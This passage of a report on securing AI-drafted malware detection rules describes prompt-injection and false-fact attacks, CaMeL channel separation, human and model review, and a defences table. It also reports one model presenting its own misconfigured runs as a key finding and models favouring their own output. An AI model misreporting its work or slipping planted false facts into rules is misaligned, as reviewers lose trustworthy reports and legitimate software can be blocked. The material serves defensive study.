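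Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model can see that a value exists but cannot read it. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection is still justified despite the small gap between the last two figures, because an attack on an applicant database worked against three agents that all had CaMeL.

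The added security made the systems less able to complete their ordinary tasks, but this loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. In a separate test of individual CaMeL against a known data-theft attack, all five attempts failed and the system still answered every ordinary query correctly. Five attempts are too few to show much by themselves, because an attack that worked 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

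These limits don't ensure that the quarantined model's answer is true. For example, a sample might falsely state that `updates.example.com` belongs to the attacker. The quarantined model then puts the domain in the rule, and the program sends the rule to review as planned. No unauthorised action has taken place, but if the reviewer approves the rule, it will cut off the accounting program's updates. This matters because false statements often succeeded in the tests where direct commands failed.

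CaMeL also supports policies that restrict what data a tool may receive, though Peters-Gill and colleagues switched them off in their experiments. A policy that barred the deployment tool from accepting anything derived from untrusted material would block every detection rule, because every rule derives from an attacker's sample or someone else's report. A workable policy needs an exception for rules that someone has approved, which makes the security of the whole system depend on that review.

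### Review by people and by models

Human approval is useful because a prompt injection cannot produce it. But a reviewer who sees only a plausible rule and the model's explanation may approve a bad rule. Ranade and colleagues asked security professionals to judge threat reports without looking anything up, and the professionals accepted 79% of the fakes. A reviewer needs to see where each condition in the rule came from and the rule's test results, and needs enough time to question them.

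Reviewing draft rules is harder when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 draft rules are manipulated, and a reviewer rejects 70% of the manipulated rules and 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer would stop seven manipulated rules, let three through and reject about 50 sound rules. About seven in every eight rejections would be mistakes. A reviewer who later learned of those mistakes might start approving rules too readily.

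A defender could have people review only the rules that could do the most harm, such as those that block popular software or add an exception to many existing rules. A second language model could review the rest, but even the best models make errors that people have to catch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

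In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set an experiment's output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. The model then presented the failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing. A model reviewing malware might make a similar and dangerous error by treating a failed sandbox run as evidence that a program is harmless. The tasks in both rounds were Epoch AI's own, such as designing graphics and planning research, so the scores do not predict how well a model would review detection rules.

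A reviewing model may also favour rules that it wrote itself. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could make it worse. Using a different model from the same developer may not prevent the bias. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies that controlled for quality still found that models favour the judgments of related models. The cause is uncertain, but models may prefer text that seems familiar.

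These results favour using a reviewing model from another developer and not telling it which system wrote the rule. Both models could still fall for the same decoy. It would be safer to have the second model propose ways the rule could fail, such as strings that the malware's author could drop or legitimate programs that the rule might match. Ordinary software could then test for these failures, so the decision would not depend on either model's opinion of the rule.

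### Defences and the evidence for them

The last row covers the tests of finished rules, which complement the limits on evidence and authority.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Main gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certifying alerts | Fake flows; allergy attacks | Needs a software flaw | Costa and colleagues tested three real worms and simulated their spread |
| Vulnerability-based signatures | Most red herrings; allergy attacks | Can miss other routes to the same flaw | Brumley and colleagues tested two real flaws, with no false positives on 1,000,000 requests for one of them |
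| Conditions tied to observed behaviour | Unused decoys; some false reports | Attackers can make a decoy necessary in one version | Inferred from work on worms |
| Provenance records | False or copied reports; bad rules that spread | A reliable source can be wrong | Jia and colleagues tested trust scores on one domain |
| Limits on each source | Flooded collections; fake flows | One attacker may use many identities | Calculation only |
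| Corroboration | False reports; harmless domains in feeds | Sources may copy one another or share planted evidence | Calculation only |
| Separation of reading from acting | Injections that aim to misuse tools | A false fact can still enter a rule | Peters-Gill and colleagues cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.0% on general tasks |
| Human review | False reports; rules with harmful exceptions | Plausible errors; too many rules to check | Professionals accepted 79% of fake reports when they could not look anything up |
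| Review by a second model | Errors that the first model missed | Self-preference; shared mistakes | Tech Times reports a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference |
| Corpus tests and staged deployment | Rules that block common software | Decoys; rare or future targets | Tests without deliberate manipulation |
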